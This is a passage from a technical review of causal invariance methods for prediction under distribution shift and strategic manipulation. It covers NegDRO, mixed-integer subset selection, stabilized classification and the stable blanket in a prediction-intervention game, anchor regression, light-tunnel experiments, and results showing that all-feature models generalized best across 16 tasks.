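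Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, do not search over subsets at all. They look for linear coefficients $b$ whose expected squared error $R_e(b)$ is the same in every environment. Their method, NegDRO, puts negative weights on some environments' errors, which is equivalent to minimizing

$$\max_{e} R_e(b) + \gamma \sum_{e} \Big(\max_{e'} R_{e'}(b) - R_e(b)\Big).$$

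The second term penalizes differences between environments. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the coefficients in the direction that lowers the function fastest, but because the function is not convex, it could stop at a poor solution. Wang and colleagues prove that every point where the descent can stop is close to the causal coefficients if each environment adds shifts to the features, the shifts differ enough between environments, and $\gamma$ is large.

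NegDRO's running time grows polynomially with the number of features. In the NegDRO paper's experiments, methods that try every subset of features took more than half an hour with 25 features. However, NegDRO's guaranteed error shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of cases, so halving it takes 16 times as many cases instead of the usual four.

Equal errors do not always identify the causal model. In one example from Wang and colleagues, each of three environments adds a shift of the same variance to a different feature. Some wrong models respond equally strongly to all three shifts, so their errors are equal. Adding an environment without a shift would rule these models out.

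The method that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026 does select subsets. It measures how far a subset is from being invariant with the score

$$I(S) = \sum_{e<f} \omega_{ef}\Big[\big\|\beta^{(e,S)} - \beta^{(f,S)}\big\|^2 + \rho\,\big(\nu^{(e,S)} - \nu^{(f,S)}\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\beta^{(e,S)}$ are the least-squares coefficients in environment $e$, $\nu^{(e,S)}$ is the mean squared error, and $\omega_{ef}$ and $\rho$ are weights. Comparing the coefficients directly can reveal changes that cancel out in pooled residuals. The method minimizes the sum of the prediction error, a multiple of this score and a penalty for each feature in the subset.

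Each feature has a switch that is either 0 or 1. If the switches can also take values in between, the problem becomes convex and much easier to solve, and its solution gives a lower bound on the objective for a group of subsets. If this bound is higher than the objective of the best subset found so far, the solver discards the group. It can therefore prove that a subset is optimal without trying all the others. If the analyst stops it early, the bounds show how far from optimal the best subset found could be.

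The exact solver's running time still rose steeply with the number of features, as the hardness result would suggest. A simpler version, which adds or removes one feature at a time, was much faster and gave essentially the same accuracy in the simulations. It was the fastest of eight methods compared on ten environments of 500 cases each, as long as there were fewer than 50 features.

| Method | How it searches | Outcomes it handles |
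|---|---|---|
| StableMate | Random stepwise selection | Numerical outcomes and class labels |
| fastICP | Removes features from the full set | Numerical, linear or nonlinear |
| Weighted penalty (Gu and colleagues) | One penalized regression | Numerical, linear |
| NegDRO | Gradient descent on the coefficients | Numerical, linear |
| Mixed-integer programming | Discards groups of subsets, or changes one feature at a time | Numerical, linear, with an additive nonlinear extension that has no guarantees |

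The mixed-integer method can't be adapted to class labels just by replacing the regression with a classifier, because its convex formulation relies on the equations for least-squares coefficients being linear, and those for logistic regression are not. Least squares could still be used with the classes coded as 0 and 1, but the score could then penalize an invariant subset. With a binary outcome, squared error can differ between environments even when the subset is invariant, just like the differences in residual variance that mislead ICP's fast test.

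## What does the method guarantee when inputs are changed after deployment?

Stabilized classification has no guarantee for the classifier it returns. The existing guarantees are for its target, the classifier that uses the true stable blanket, and they depend on who changes the features, what those people want and how much they can change them. Kühne and colleagues analyse this as a game between someone who makes predictions and someone who reacts to them.

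### The prediction-intervention game

In this game, a leader, such as an insurer or a lender, publishes a predictor $f$. A follower studies $f$ and then intervenes on some of the features for the follower's own benefit. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game.

The follower may replace the equation of any feature that has an arrow from $E$, but not the equation for $Y$. The new equation can be a constant, pure noise or a rule that uses other features. Each choice corresponds to an environment $e$, and $\mathcal{E}$ now stands for all the environments that may occur after deployment, including the training environments. The follower picks an environment with the highest utility $V_e(f)$, and the leader wants a low expected loss $R_e(f)$ there:

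$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}^*(f)} R_e(f), \qquad \mathcal{E}^*(f) = \underset{e \in \mathcal{E}}{\arg\max}\; V_e(f).$$

If several environments are equally good for the follower, the formula counts the one that is worst for the leader.

The predictor affects the result through both the loss in each environment and the follower's choice of environment. Problems with this nested structure are hard to solve in general, and Kühne and colleagues compare particular predictors rather than derive the leader's best strategy.

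In practice, many people each change their own features, rather than a single follower changing equations for a whole population. The leader's loss is the same in both cases if each person picks the best values given what they know at the time, and if some conditions hold on what people can observe. This is because people's choices together form a rule that turns what they know into feature values, and such a rule is an intervention.

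Authorized-user accounts in credit scoring are a real case. The leader is a company that develops credit scores, such as FICO, and the followers are applicants who pay between \$1,000 and \$2,000 to be added to a stranger's account, which is called piggybacking. In 2007 FICO announced that its next model would ignore authorized-user accounts. However, US rules require lenders to consider accounts that applicants share with a spouse, and credit records do not show which authorized users are spouses. After warnings that ignoring the accounts might break these rules, FICO only reduced their weight. Google had more freedom in a similar case. It stopped using a hidden keywords field to rank pages because website owners were filling the field with irrelevant terms to attract visitors.

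Two older lines of research study similar problems. In strategic classification, people change their features to get a better prediction, and a cost function describes how hard each change is for them. The basic model ignores any effect of these changes on $Y$. Causal extensions include that effect, but the leader has to know the cost function or publish several predictors and watch how people respond. Performative prediction covers any change a deployed model causes in the data, and its main results concern repeated retraining on the changed data. In the prediction-intervention game, the leader chooses once, before seeing any response, and relies on the causal graph.

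### The stable blanket against the direct causes

A cautious leader might use only the direct causes of $Y$, so that nobody can change the prediction by manipulating an effect of $Y$. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket is at least as good for the leader against two kinds of follower:

- An adversary, who wants the leader's loss to be as high as possible, so that $V_e(f) = R_e(f)$.
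- A follower who wants high or low predictions and may have to pay for changes, so that $V_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_e[\alpha + \beta f(X) - c_e(X)]$. The cost $c_e$ must not depend on $f$.

Applicants who want a high credit score have a positive $\beta$, and drivers who want a low predicted risk have a negative one.

The proof uses the earlier result that the stable-blanket predictor $f_{\mathrm{SB}}$ has at most the expected loss of the parent-based predictor $f_{\mathrm{PA}}$ in every environment. Its highest loss over all environments is then also at most as high, which settles the case of the adversary. For the other follower, both predictors are conditional means of $Y$ given an invariant subset, so their average prediction is correct in every environment:

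$$\mathbb{E}_e[f_{\mathrm{SB}}(X)] = \mathbb{E}_e[Y] = \mathbb{E}_e[f_{\mathrm{PA}}(X)].$$

Switching between the two predictors therefore doesn't change the follower's utility in any environment, so the follower makes the same choice under both. In the chosen environment, the stable blanket predicts at least as well as the other predictor.

The equation also limits what followers can gain by changing their inputs. For example, if a lender predicts repayment with the exact conditional mean given an invariant subset of features, applicants as a group can raise their average predicted repayment only by raising their average actual repayment.

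With other objectives, the parents can be the better choice. In an example from Kühne and colleagues, the follower sets $X_1$ to 0 or 1, $Y$ is 1 with probability $1/2 - X_1/6$, and $X_2 = X_1 Y$. The only parent of $Y$ is $X_1$, and the stable blanket is $\{X_1, X_2\}$. When $X_1 = 1$, $X_2$ equals $Y$, so the stable blanket predicts perfectly. The leader's loss is the Brier score, and the follower wants to minimize the average squared prediction.

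| | $X_1 = 0$ | $X_1 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's loss with the parent | 1/4 | 2/9 |
| Leader's loss with the stable blanket | 1/4 | 0 |
| Average squared prediction with the parent | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| Average squared prediction with the stable blanket | 1/4 | 1/3 |

When the leader uses the parent-based predictor, the follower sets $X_1 = 1$ and the leader's loss is 2/9. The loss rises to 1/4 with the stable blanket, because the follower then sets $X_1 = 0$, where prediction is harder. This happens even though the stable blanket predicts at least as well as the parent-based predictor in both environments.

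The follower's objective here is unusual, but an ordinary approval threshold can have the same effect. Suppose $Y = 1$ means that an applicant repays, the lender approves everyone with a predicted probability of at least 0.3, and $X_1 = 0$ costs applicants slightly more than $X_1 = 1$. The parent-based predictions are 1/2 at $X_1 = 0$ and 1/3 at $X_1 = 1$, so everyone is approved either way and applicants choose the cheaper $X_1 = 1$. With the stable blanket, the lender would approve only a third of them at $X_1 = 1$, so they choose $X_1 = 0$. The lender's loss is again 2/9 with the parents and 1/4 with the stable blanket. Many classifiers are used to make yes-or-no decisions, and the guarantee for followers who want high or low predictions does not cover people who care only about the decision.

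### Preparing for the worst case

A leader who doesn't know what the follower wants can prepare for the worst environment instead. The follower can only choose from $\mathcal{E}$, so for every predictor

$$\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}^*(f)} R_e(f) \;\le\; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R_e(f).$$

The right-hand side is the worst-case risk, which doesn't depend on the follower's objective. The two sides are equal if the follower is an adversary.

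*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* has an early theorem about this risk. For an invariant subset $S$, let $\mathcal{P}_S$ be the set of all distributions, subject to a technical condition, in which $Y$ given $X_S$ has the same distribution as in training. The theorem is that no continuous function of the features has a lower worst-case squared error over $\mathcal{P}_S$ than the conditional mean $f_S$. Kühne and colleagues extend the theorem to class labels and to losses such as cross-entropy.

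We can prove this by taking any distribution in $\mathcal{P}_S$ and making the features outside $S$ independent of everything else, without changing $Y$ and $X_S$. The new distribution is also in $\mathcal{P}_S$, and $f_S$ has the same loss on it as before. The features outside $S$ now carry no information about $Y$, so no predictor can have a lower loss than $f_S$ on this distribution. Every other predictor's worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as that of $f_S$.

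The leader cannot use this theorem to choose between invariant subsets, because each one is optimal for its own set of distributions. In the running example with the second child $W$, both $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, W\}$ are invariant. The distributions for $\{X_1\}$ include some in which $W$ is a coin flip, although no permitted intervention can change the equation for $W$. Protecting against those distributions has no benefit here and reduces accuracy. The theorem also assumes that $S$ is still invariant after deployment, which nobody can test on training data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call this a strong assumption but believe that no useful guarantee is possible without one like it.

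Kühne and colleagues fix the set of environments first and then ask whether any predictor has a lower worst-case risk than the stable blanket, including predictors that use forbidden descendants. They prove that none does if the follower can make strong enough interventions. For every environment $e$, there must be another environment $e'$ with two properties:

- The features in the stable blanket have the same distribution as in $e$.
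- The forbidden descendants add no information about $Y$ once the other features are known.

In $e'$, the best prediction from all the features is the stable-blanket prediction, so every predictor $f$ satisfies

$$R_{e'}(f) \ge R_{e'}(f_{\mathrm{SB}}) = R_e(f_{\mathrm{SB}}).$$

The equality holds because $Y$ and the stable-blanket features have the same joint distribution in both environments. Since the argument applies to every $e$, including the one where the stable blanket does worst, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk. The follower only needs to be able to come arbitrarily close to such an environment.

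Two simpler conditions guarantee that $e'$ exists. First, the follower must be able to replace every manipulated child of $Y$ with pure noise and leave everything else unchanged. Second, any child of $Y$ downstream of a manipulated child must also be open to manipulation. These conditions are plausible if, for example, the children of a health outcome are questionnaires that patients fill in themselves, and changing one answer does not affect the others.

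The result is consistent with an older one for linear models, discussed by Bühlmann, that the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case risk under arbitrarily strong interventions on the features. If every feature can be manipulated, no child of $Y$ is safe to use as a predictor, so the stable blanket contains only the parents of $Y$.

#### The running example without strong interventions

If interventions are limited, other predictors can have a lower worst-case risk than the stable blanket predictor, even in the running example $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$. Suppose only the environments $e = 1, 2, 3$ and 8 can occur. The stable blanket is $\{X_1\}$, and its predictor gives a probability of 0.25 when $X_1 = 0$ and 0.75 when $X_1 = 1$. Another rule also uses $X_2$. When $X_1 = 0$, it predicts 0.35 if $X_2 = 1$ and 0.15 if $X_2 = 0$. When $X_1 = 1$, it predicts 0.70 if $X_2 = 1$ and 0.80 if $X_2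 = 0$. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Predictor | $e=1$ | $e=2$ | $e=3$ | $e=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{X_1\}$ | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Rule with both features | 0.146 | 0.165 | 0.179 | 0.183 |

The rule is better in all four environments because $X_1 = 1$ is common exactly where $X_2$ is unreliable, so $X_1$ indicates how far to trust $X_2$. If the follower can also replace $X_2$ with a coin flip without changing $X_1$, the rule does worse than $\{X_1\}$, which has the lowest possible worst-case risk. An analyst also could not have found this rule from the three training environments, because it depends on what happens at $e = 8$.

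### When a forbidden feature is still useful

The condition on children downstream of a manipulated child is also necessary. Kühne and colleagues show this with an example in which $Y$ is a fair coin and $X_1$ can be thought of as a measurement of it. The follower controls $X_2$, a switch on the measuring instrument, and may set it depending on $Y$. $X_1$ equals $Y$ when the switch is off ($X_2 = 0$) and is wrong with probability $p < 1/2$ when it is on.

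The switch is a manipulated child of $Y$, and the measurement is downstream of it, so both are forbidden and the stable blanket is empty. With no features to use, the classifier always predicts 1/2, which gives a Brier score of 1/4.

A much better predictor trusts the measurement fully when the switch is off. When the switch is on, it predicts $1-p$ if $X_1 = 1$ and $p$ if $X_1 = 0$. Its Brier score is 0 with the switch off and $p(1-p)$ with the switch on, so in every environment

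$$R_e(f) = P_e(X_2 = 1)\; p(1-p) \;\le\; p(1-p) \;<\; \tfrac14.$$

With $p = 0.1$, the score is at most 0.09. The follower can make the measurement somewhat worse but can't make it useless.

Stabilized classification cannot find this predictor, because $\{X_1, X_2\}$ is not invariant. Suppose $p = 0.1$ and the follower turns the switch on in 90 percent of cases with $Y = 1$ and 10 percent of cases with $Y = 0$. When both features are 1, the probability that $Y = 1$ is then 99 percent. If the follower reverses the two percentages, this probability falls to 50 percent. A powerful test would reject every subset except the empty one, and the method would return the constant 1/2.

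For numerical outcomes and squared error, Kühne and colleagues prove that every graph that violates the condition has some model in which the stable blanket does not have the lowest worst-case risk. But every graph also has a model in which it does, so when a graph violates the condition, the graph alone is not enough to determine which is the case.

#### Using all the stable features can also be wrong

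The better predictor in the switch example estimates $Y$ from $X_1$ as if someone had set the switch without regard to $Y$. In causal notation it is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_1, \mathrm{do}(x_2)]$, where $\mathrm{do}(x_2)$ means setting $X_2$ to $x_2$ by intervention. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) studies predictors of this kind for numerical outcomes. In that paper, a feature is stable if its own equation never changes, so the stable set in the switch example is $\{X_1\}$, although the stable blanket is empty.

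Liu and colleagues prove that a predictor using all the stable features has the lowest worst-case risk if the graph meets the same condition on children downstream of a manipulated child. In that case, the predictor is the same as the stable-blanket predictor. If the condition fails, they argue, using fewer stable features can be better. Their counterexample, as printed, has two different values for one probability, but Kühne and colleagues give a consistent example on the same graph.

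In that example, $Y$ is $-1$, 0 or 1 with equal probability. When the switch is off, $X_1$ is a coin flip. When it is on, $X_1$ is 1 if $Y$ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The predictor that uses the stable feature $X_1$ predicts 0 when the switch is off. When the switch is on, it predicts 1/2 if $X_1 = 1$ and $-1$ if $X_1 = 0$. The alternative is to always predict 0, the mean of $Y$. The table gives the expected squared errors.

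| Environment | With $X_1$ | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training: switch on in 3/4 of cases with $Y = \pm 1$ and 1/4 of cases with $Y = 0$ | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Switch on only when $Y = 0$ | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Switch always off | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The predictor with $X_1$ is much better in training but has the higher worst-case risk. A follower can choose to turn the switch on only in cases where the prediction of 1/2 is wrong and 0 would have been right. An earlier method for such predictors chose by training error, which would select the wrong predictor here.

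Liu and colleagues instead estimate the worst-case risk of each candidate set. They prove that a worst possible manipulation sets each changeable feature using a fixed rule based on its direct causes, and they train a neural network to find the rule that increases the prediction error most. When they predicted the severity of Alzheimer's disease, ranking the candidate sets by estimated risk gave much the same order as ranking them by their largest error across patient groups, but ranking them by validation error did not. Stabilized classification has no comparable step, and adding one would require knowing or estimating parts of the causal graph, which the method was designed to avoid.

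### Choosing subsets or learning a function

The switch example is one of several in which a well-chosen function of all the features beats every invariant subset. Methods that learn such functions directly are more flexible, but the form of invariance they use can be weaker.

One such method is invariant risk minimization. If its loss counts only wrong answers, it accepts $X_2$ in the running example, because it checks only that copying $X_2$ is optimal in all three training environments. A training environment with $e$ above 5 would have exposed the problem, because copying is not optimal there.

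Kühne and colleagues' remedy is to use a loss that scores the predicted probabilities. This also works without such an environment, and $X_1$ still passes. The weakness in this example therefore comes from the choice of loss.

In another of their examples, changing the loss does not help. The outcome $Y$ is pure noise with variance 1, and there are two features:

$$X_1 = \delta_E + Y + \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_2 = \delta_E + \varepsilon_2.$$

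The environment adds the same shift $\delta_E$ to both features, and the noise terms have variance 1. The stable blanket is empty because $X_1$ is a manipulated child of $Y$ and $X_2$ has no link to $Y$ once $X_1$ is excluded. The best invariant subset therefore gives the prediction 0, with an expected squared error of 1.

Subtracting $X_2$ from $X_1$ removes the shift, so $X_2$ serves as a reference for correcting $X_1$. The function $f(x) = (x_1 - x_2)/3$ has an error of 2/3 in every training environment. It also passes every invariance check one might apply there. The expected loss and the distributions of the predictions, the residuals, and $Y$ given the prediction are all the same across environments.

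After deployment, someone replaces $X_1$ with unrelated noise of variance 1 but leaves $X_2$ alone. The error of the learned function rises to

$$1 + \frac{2 + \delta^2}{9},$$

where $\delta$ is the shift that still affects $X_2$. Without a shift this is 1.22, and with a shift of 3 it is 2.22. The constant prediction still has an error of 1. The learned function relied on both features shifting together, which was true in training but is no law of the system. Subsets are safer if people can manipulate the features separately.

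Whether this matters to the leader depends on the follower. Suppose $\delta = -1$ and the follower can either leave $X_1$ as it is or replace it with noise. The learned function has a worst-case error of 4/3, so the constant is better in the worst case. But a follower who wants low predictions will leave $X_1$ alone, because replacing it would raise the average prediction from 0 to 1/3. The learned function then has an error of only 2/3, while a leader who chose the constant to prepare for the worst case would have an error of 1.

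Kühne and colleagues also prefer subsets of features for practical reasons. An auditor can check which features a classifier uses, and users need to measure only those features. The choice of features determines what people can do to get a more favorable prediction. If an insurer bases premiums only on a car's safety equipment, drivers can lower their premium only by making the car safer.

### When the size of the shifts is known

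Invariant subsets protect against very strong interventions, but Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Anchor regression* that changes are rarely arbitrarily large in practice. They consider exact invariance too conservative when changes are moderate. Anchor regression, which Pfister and colleagues compared with stabilized regression, protects against shifts up to a chosen size.

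The method is for linear models. Let $r = Y - b^\top X$ be the residual for coefficients $b$, with all variables centred at zero, and let $\bar r_E$ be the mean residual in the environment that a case comes from. Anchor regression minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar r_E)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\bar r_E^{\,2}\big].$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on differences between environments. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this quantity equals the worst-case squared error over all shifts that are in the directions seen in training and have a mean square up to $\gamma$ times as large as in training.

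The earlier linear example shows the benefit. There $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise plus a shift that depends on the environment. Suppose the variance of the shift is 1 in training and the analyst expects it to be up to eight times as large later. With $\gamma = 8$, anchor regression gives $X_1$ a weight of 0.9 and $X_2$ a weight of 0.1. The table gives the expected squared error for different mean squares of the shift after deployment.

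| Predictor | No shift | 8 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on both features | 0.56 | 1.44 | 11.67 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 8$ | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.82 |
| Stable blanket $\{X_1\}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Anchor regression is the better choice if the analyst is confident about the size limit. It can also handle environments that act directly on $Y$ or on hidden variables, in which case there may be no invariant subset. Bühlmann suggests setting $\gamma$ according to how much change one expects or wants protection against, or choosing it to minimise the worst error on held-out environments.

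The guarantee does not cover shifts that differ in form from those in training. In the example where both features shift together, anchor regression with a very large $\gamma$ learns the function $(x_1 - x_2)/3$, which fails once someone manipulates $X_1$ alone. The theory also assumes a linear model with additive shifts, so it does not apply directly to predicted probabilities for class labels.

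### From the true stable blanket to a trained classifier

All the guarantees for the stable blanket assume that the leader knows this set and the exact probability of $Y$ given its features. Stabilized classification has to estimate both from the training environments. It can fail to find the stable blanket even with unlimited data if those environments never changed a feature that someone later manipulates.

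With limited data, if the stable blanket is invariant, a valid invariance test accepts it with probability at least $1 - \alpha_{\mathrm{inv}}$. But if the test also wrongly accepts another subset, the prediction filter can still discard the stable blanket. The method therefore has no equivalent of ICP's guarantee for limited data.

Even if every subset in the ensemble is invariant, averaging their predictions usually doesn't give the stable-blanket predictor, and the ensemble keeps only part of the guarantee. With exact probabilities, each member's average prediction equals the average outcome in every environment, so the ensemble's does too. A follower who simply wants high or low predictions therefore makes the same choice as if the leader used the parents or the stable blanket. But weak members can make the ensemble less accurate than the parents alone, so the leader is no longer guaranteed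 to do at least as well as with the parents.

Estimation errors in the classifier give the follower another opening. Let $\hat f_S = f_S + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the error in the estimated probability. For an invariant subset and the Brier score,

$$R_e(\hat f_S) = R_e(f_S) + \mathbb{E}_e\big[\Delta(X_S)^2\big].$$

The follower can't change $\Delta$ but can change how often each combination of features occurs. Suppose the estimate is off by 0.3 for a combination that makes up 1 percent of the training cases and is exact everywhere else. The error adds 0.0009 to the expected loss in training. If the follower moves everyone to that combination, the error adds 0.09. More training data reduces such errors, but interventions can also produce combinations that never occurred in training, where the classifier has to extrapolate. Kühne and colleagues leave a finite-sample analysis to future work.

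## What have experiments shown?

Kühne and colleagues ran stabilized classification on one real system, a light tunnel. The tunnel is one of the Causal Chambers, physical devices that Juan Gamella and colleagues provide for testing causal methods. A lamp with separate red, green and blue settings shines past three pairs of sensors, and each pair measures infrared and visible light. Two polarizing filters and a small infrared LED affect only the third pair.

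### The light tunnel experiment

The label $Y$ is 1 if the first infrared sensor reads above 12,500. The seven features are the three light settings and the readings of the second and third pairs of sensors.

The researchers measured each case twice. They first drew random light settings and read the first infrared sensor, whose reading determined $Y$. They then set the LED and the angle of one polarizer according to $Y$ and measured again with the same light settings. The third pair's readings are therefore effects of $Y$ that the environment manipulates, like $X_2$ in the running example. In the environments below, the LED and the polarizer stay at zero when $Y = 0$.

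| Environment | LED brightness if $Y=1$ | Polarizer angle if $Y=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Training 0 | 0 | 0° |
| Training 1 | 20 | 50° |
| Training 2 | 8 | 20° |
| Reference | 12 | 30° |

The LED raises the third infrared reading and the polarizer lowers it. In training the LED had the larger effect, so a high reading was a good sign that $Y = 1$.

The algorithm used 10,000 cases from each training environment. With the settings described earlier (both levels at 0.05, and TRAM-GCM with random forests as the invariance test), only one of the 128 subsets passed both filters. It contained the three light settings and the second pair of sensors. Kühne and colleagues compared the resulting classifier with four random forests on hand-picked feature sets: the light settings alone, the light settings with the second infrared sensor, the light settings with the whole second pair, and all seven features.

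The follower tries to minimize the average prediction by changing how the LED and the polarizer respond to $Y$. There are 49 candidate environments, some of which reverse the training pattern so that the LED lights up when $Y = 0$. For each classifier, the follower picks the environment with the lowest average prediction on 500 cases, and the leader's squared error is then measured on another 500 cases from that environment. A bound restricts the follower to the environments closest to the reference, and Kühne and colleagues report results with 1, 2, 5, 12 and 24 environments available.

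The follower could noticeably lower the average prediction only against the classifier with all seven features. When the bound was loose, that classifier had the highest error of the five. Once the follower had at least five environments to choose from, stabilized classification had the lowest error, tied with the hand-chosen set that contains the same features. With one or two environments, stabilized classification did not have the lowest error. The classifier with all seven features probably did, since those environments resemble the training data.

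The list of environments suggests why five are enough. In two of the five environments closest to the reference, the LED is off but the polarizer still turns when $Y = 1$. The third pair's readings therefore drop in exactly the cases that the classifier associates with a high infrared reading.

### Why the documented graph gives a worse set

Gamella and colleagues publish partial information about which parts of the tunnel affect which others. An analyst who treats it as complete would draw a graph with arrows from the light settings to every sensor and none between the sensors. In that graph, the second pair gives no further information about the first once the light settings are known, so the stable blanket contains only the light settings. The classifier that used only the light settings had a higher error in the reference environment than the one that also used the second pair.

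This graph implies that readings at different positions are independent given the light settings, but Kühne and colleagues report that tests on the pooled training data rejected this with p-values below 0.001. They suspect a hidden common cause, such as background light that reaches all the sensors. The second pair would then help to predict $Y$, because it indicates how much background light there was when the first sensor took its reading. If this hidden cause is added to the graph, the stable blanket is the set that the algorithm selected. According to the documentation, a missing arrow does not rule out hidden common causes.

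The most encouraging result of the experiment is that the algorithm, which had no graph, found a better set of features than a reader of the documentation would have.

### What the experiment leaves untested

The follower could only affect the third pair of sensors, so any classifier that ignored that pair was safe by design. The experiment tests whether the algorithm can leave out the third pair and keep the second. It does not test what happens when a follower moves people towards feature values where the classifier fits badly, because the follower could not affect the features that the selected classifier uses.

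Only one subset survived, so there was nothing to average, and the most-predictive rule would have chosen the same subset. Large samples make a single survivor likely. If the loss varied from case to case about as much as in the running example, a subset would have to come within about 0.005 of the best accepted subset's cross-entropy to stay in the ensemble with 30,000 cases. The invariance test also probably had high power with so large a sample, so the experiment provides little evidence about the failures that a weak test causes.

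Kühne and colleagues did not vary the two levels, and they used one device and one prediction task. They compared the method only with random forests on fixed feature sets, not with invariant risk minimization or any other method that learns from several environments. The results also cover only 24 of the 49 environments. Those 24 include only the mildest reversals of the training pattern, and a follower with access to the rest might have harmed the classifier with all features more.

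### Simulated games with known feature sets

Kühne and colleagues also simulated the game on the five-feature graph, in which $Y$ has the parents $X_1$ and $X_2$ and the stable blanket adds the child $X_3$. The outcome is numerical. Instead of running the selection algorithm, they compared predictors using three feature sets fixed in advance: the parents, the stable blanket and all five features. The follower perturbs $X_1$ and $X_4$ by at most $b$, using neural networks trained either to maximise the leader's error or to minimise the average prediction.

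In the linear version, the leader knows the exact conditional means. Without any perturbation, the expected squared error with all five features is only 0.016, compared with the earlier values of 0.16 for the parents and 0.083 for the stable blanket. If the follower simply adds a constant $c$ to $X_4$, the errors of the parents and the stable blanket do not change, while the error with all features becomes approximately

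$$0.016 + 0.33\,c^2.$$

The stable blanket is then better for any shift above about 0.45, a seventh of the standard deviation of $X_4$. The simulated follower was more capable than this, because the networks could vary the perturbation from case to case based on $Y$ and $X_2$. As the theory predicts, the errors with the parents and with the stable blanket stayed constant as the bound rose, while the error with all features increased sharply.

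The nonlinear version is closer to practice because the leader must learn each predictor from data. With 50,000 training cases, the ranking was the same, but the errors of the parent and stable-blanket predictors now rose slightly with the bound $b$. For the parent predictor, the whole increase between $b = 0.25$ and $b = 1$ came from fitting errors that the follower exploited.

For the stable blanket, about 80 percent of the increase occurred because the follower made $Y$ harder to predict, so that even the exact conditional mean became less accurate. In this version $X_3$ equals $\tanh(1.2\,Y) + 0.45\,Y^2$ plus noise. This curve has its lowest point near $Y = -0.7$, where small changes in $Y$ hardly affect $X_3$. The follower lowered $X_1$ in most cases, which moved $Y$ towards values at which $X_3$ carries less information about it. More training data reduces the fitting error but not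 this part of the increase. The stable blanket still predicted better than the parents at every bound.

### Results for stabilized regression

Pfister and colleagues tested the parent method more broadly, on 1,000 data sets simulated from random linear models with ten features. Each data set had five training environments and ten test environments of 250 cases each, and the shifts were much stronger in the test environments. They compared the method with least squares, the lasso, anchor regression and instrumental variables regression.

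In 542 of the data sets, the stable blanket was equal to the Markov blanket, so no feature was risky to use. All the methods performed about equally well on these data sets, except instrumental variables regression, which was slightly worse. On the other 458, only stabilized regression and instrumental variables regression kept their accuracy in the test environments, and stabilized regression was the better of the two.

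A second simulation had 1,000 features and only 100 cases per environment, and the environments shifted each child of $Y$ with probability 0.9. Stabilized regression first used a lasso-type penalty to reduce the features to ten. The two blankets differed in 357 of the 1,000 data sets. The results followed the same pattern as in the first simulation, but stabilized regression had a larger advantage over instrumental variables regression.

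Pfister and colleagues also checked whether the method finds the right features. They used 386 data sets from the first simulation, all those with a non-empty stable blanket and at least one unstable feature in the Markov blanket. Stabilized regression ranked the features of the stable blanket higher than any competitor did. The difference between its versions with and without the invariance test identified the unstable features best.

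The simulations tested the method under favourable conditions. The models were linear, there were no hidden common causes, and the test shifts were up to ten times as large as those in training. The results show that the method works when its assumptions hold and the shifts are large, but they do not measure how often real data meet these conditions.

The application to mouse genes used real data from 57 inbred strains, with diet as the environment. The data for the cholesterol gene described earlier had 315 measurements of 3,939 proteins. Pfister and colleagues evaluated the method on seven known biological pathways, which are groups of genes that work together. They used each gene in a pathway as the outcome in turn, and counted how many of the pathway's other genes a method ranked ahead of its tenth false discovery.

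Stabilized regression outperformed the other methods for the ribosome pathway when gene activity was measured as messenger RNA. Across all seven pathways, it was usually at least as good and often better, though by a smaller margin. With protein measurements, ranking genes by their plain correlation with the outcome often worked very well. Pfister and colleagues suggest this is because proteins are closer to the biological processes and so reflect functional relations more directly.

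This study measures how well the method finds related genes. It didn't hold out a diet to test whether predictions carry over to it, so it is weak evidence about accuracy in a new environment.

### Sixteen tasks where all features won

The strongest evidence against selecting features on causal grounds comes from Nastl and Hardt (2024), *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They collected 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set comes divided into domains (environments). They trained models on some domains and measured accuracy both in those domains and in held-out ones.

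For every task, they sorted the features by consulting published research and, for two hospital tasks, a medical practitioner:

- Causal features almost certainly affect the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue.
- Arguably causal features include these and any others that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them.
- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

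In the diabetes prediction task, for example, 4 of the 25 features are causal, including education and former smoking. Another 13, such as obesity and diet, are only arguably causal, since people often change how they eat after a diagnosis. High blood pressure is one of the anti-causal features.

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, using standard methods such as boosted decision trees as well as methods designed for new domains. Within statistical error, models with all features were the most accurate in both the old and the new domains in all 16 tasks. Models with the arguably causal features came second, and models with the causal features came last. The drop in accuracy between domains was no smaller for causal models, and in 7 of the 16 tasks it was significantly smaller with all features.

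Some of the causal sets were very small. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt counted 5 of 7,491 features as causal, and in 7 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common label. The comparison with the arguably causal features is more informative, because a handful of features can be expected to predict worse than thousands. In 15 tasks, the drop in accuracy with the arguably causal features was indistinguishable from the drop with all features.

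In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. This fits the theory of the stable blanket, which keeps the effects of the outcome whose equations do not change. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, invariant risk minimization and related methods that search for invariance never did better than standard models with the arguably causal features. ICP, which also searches for invariance, selected any features as causes in only one of six tasks.

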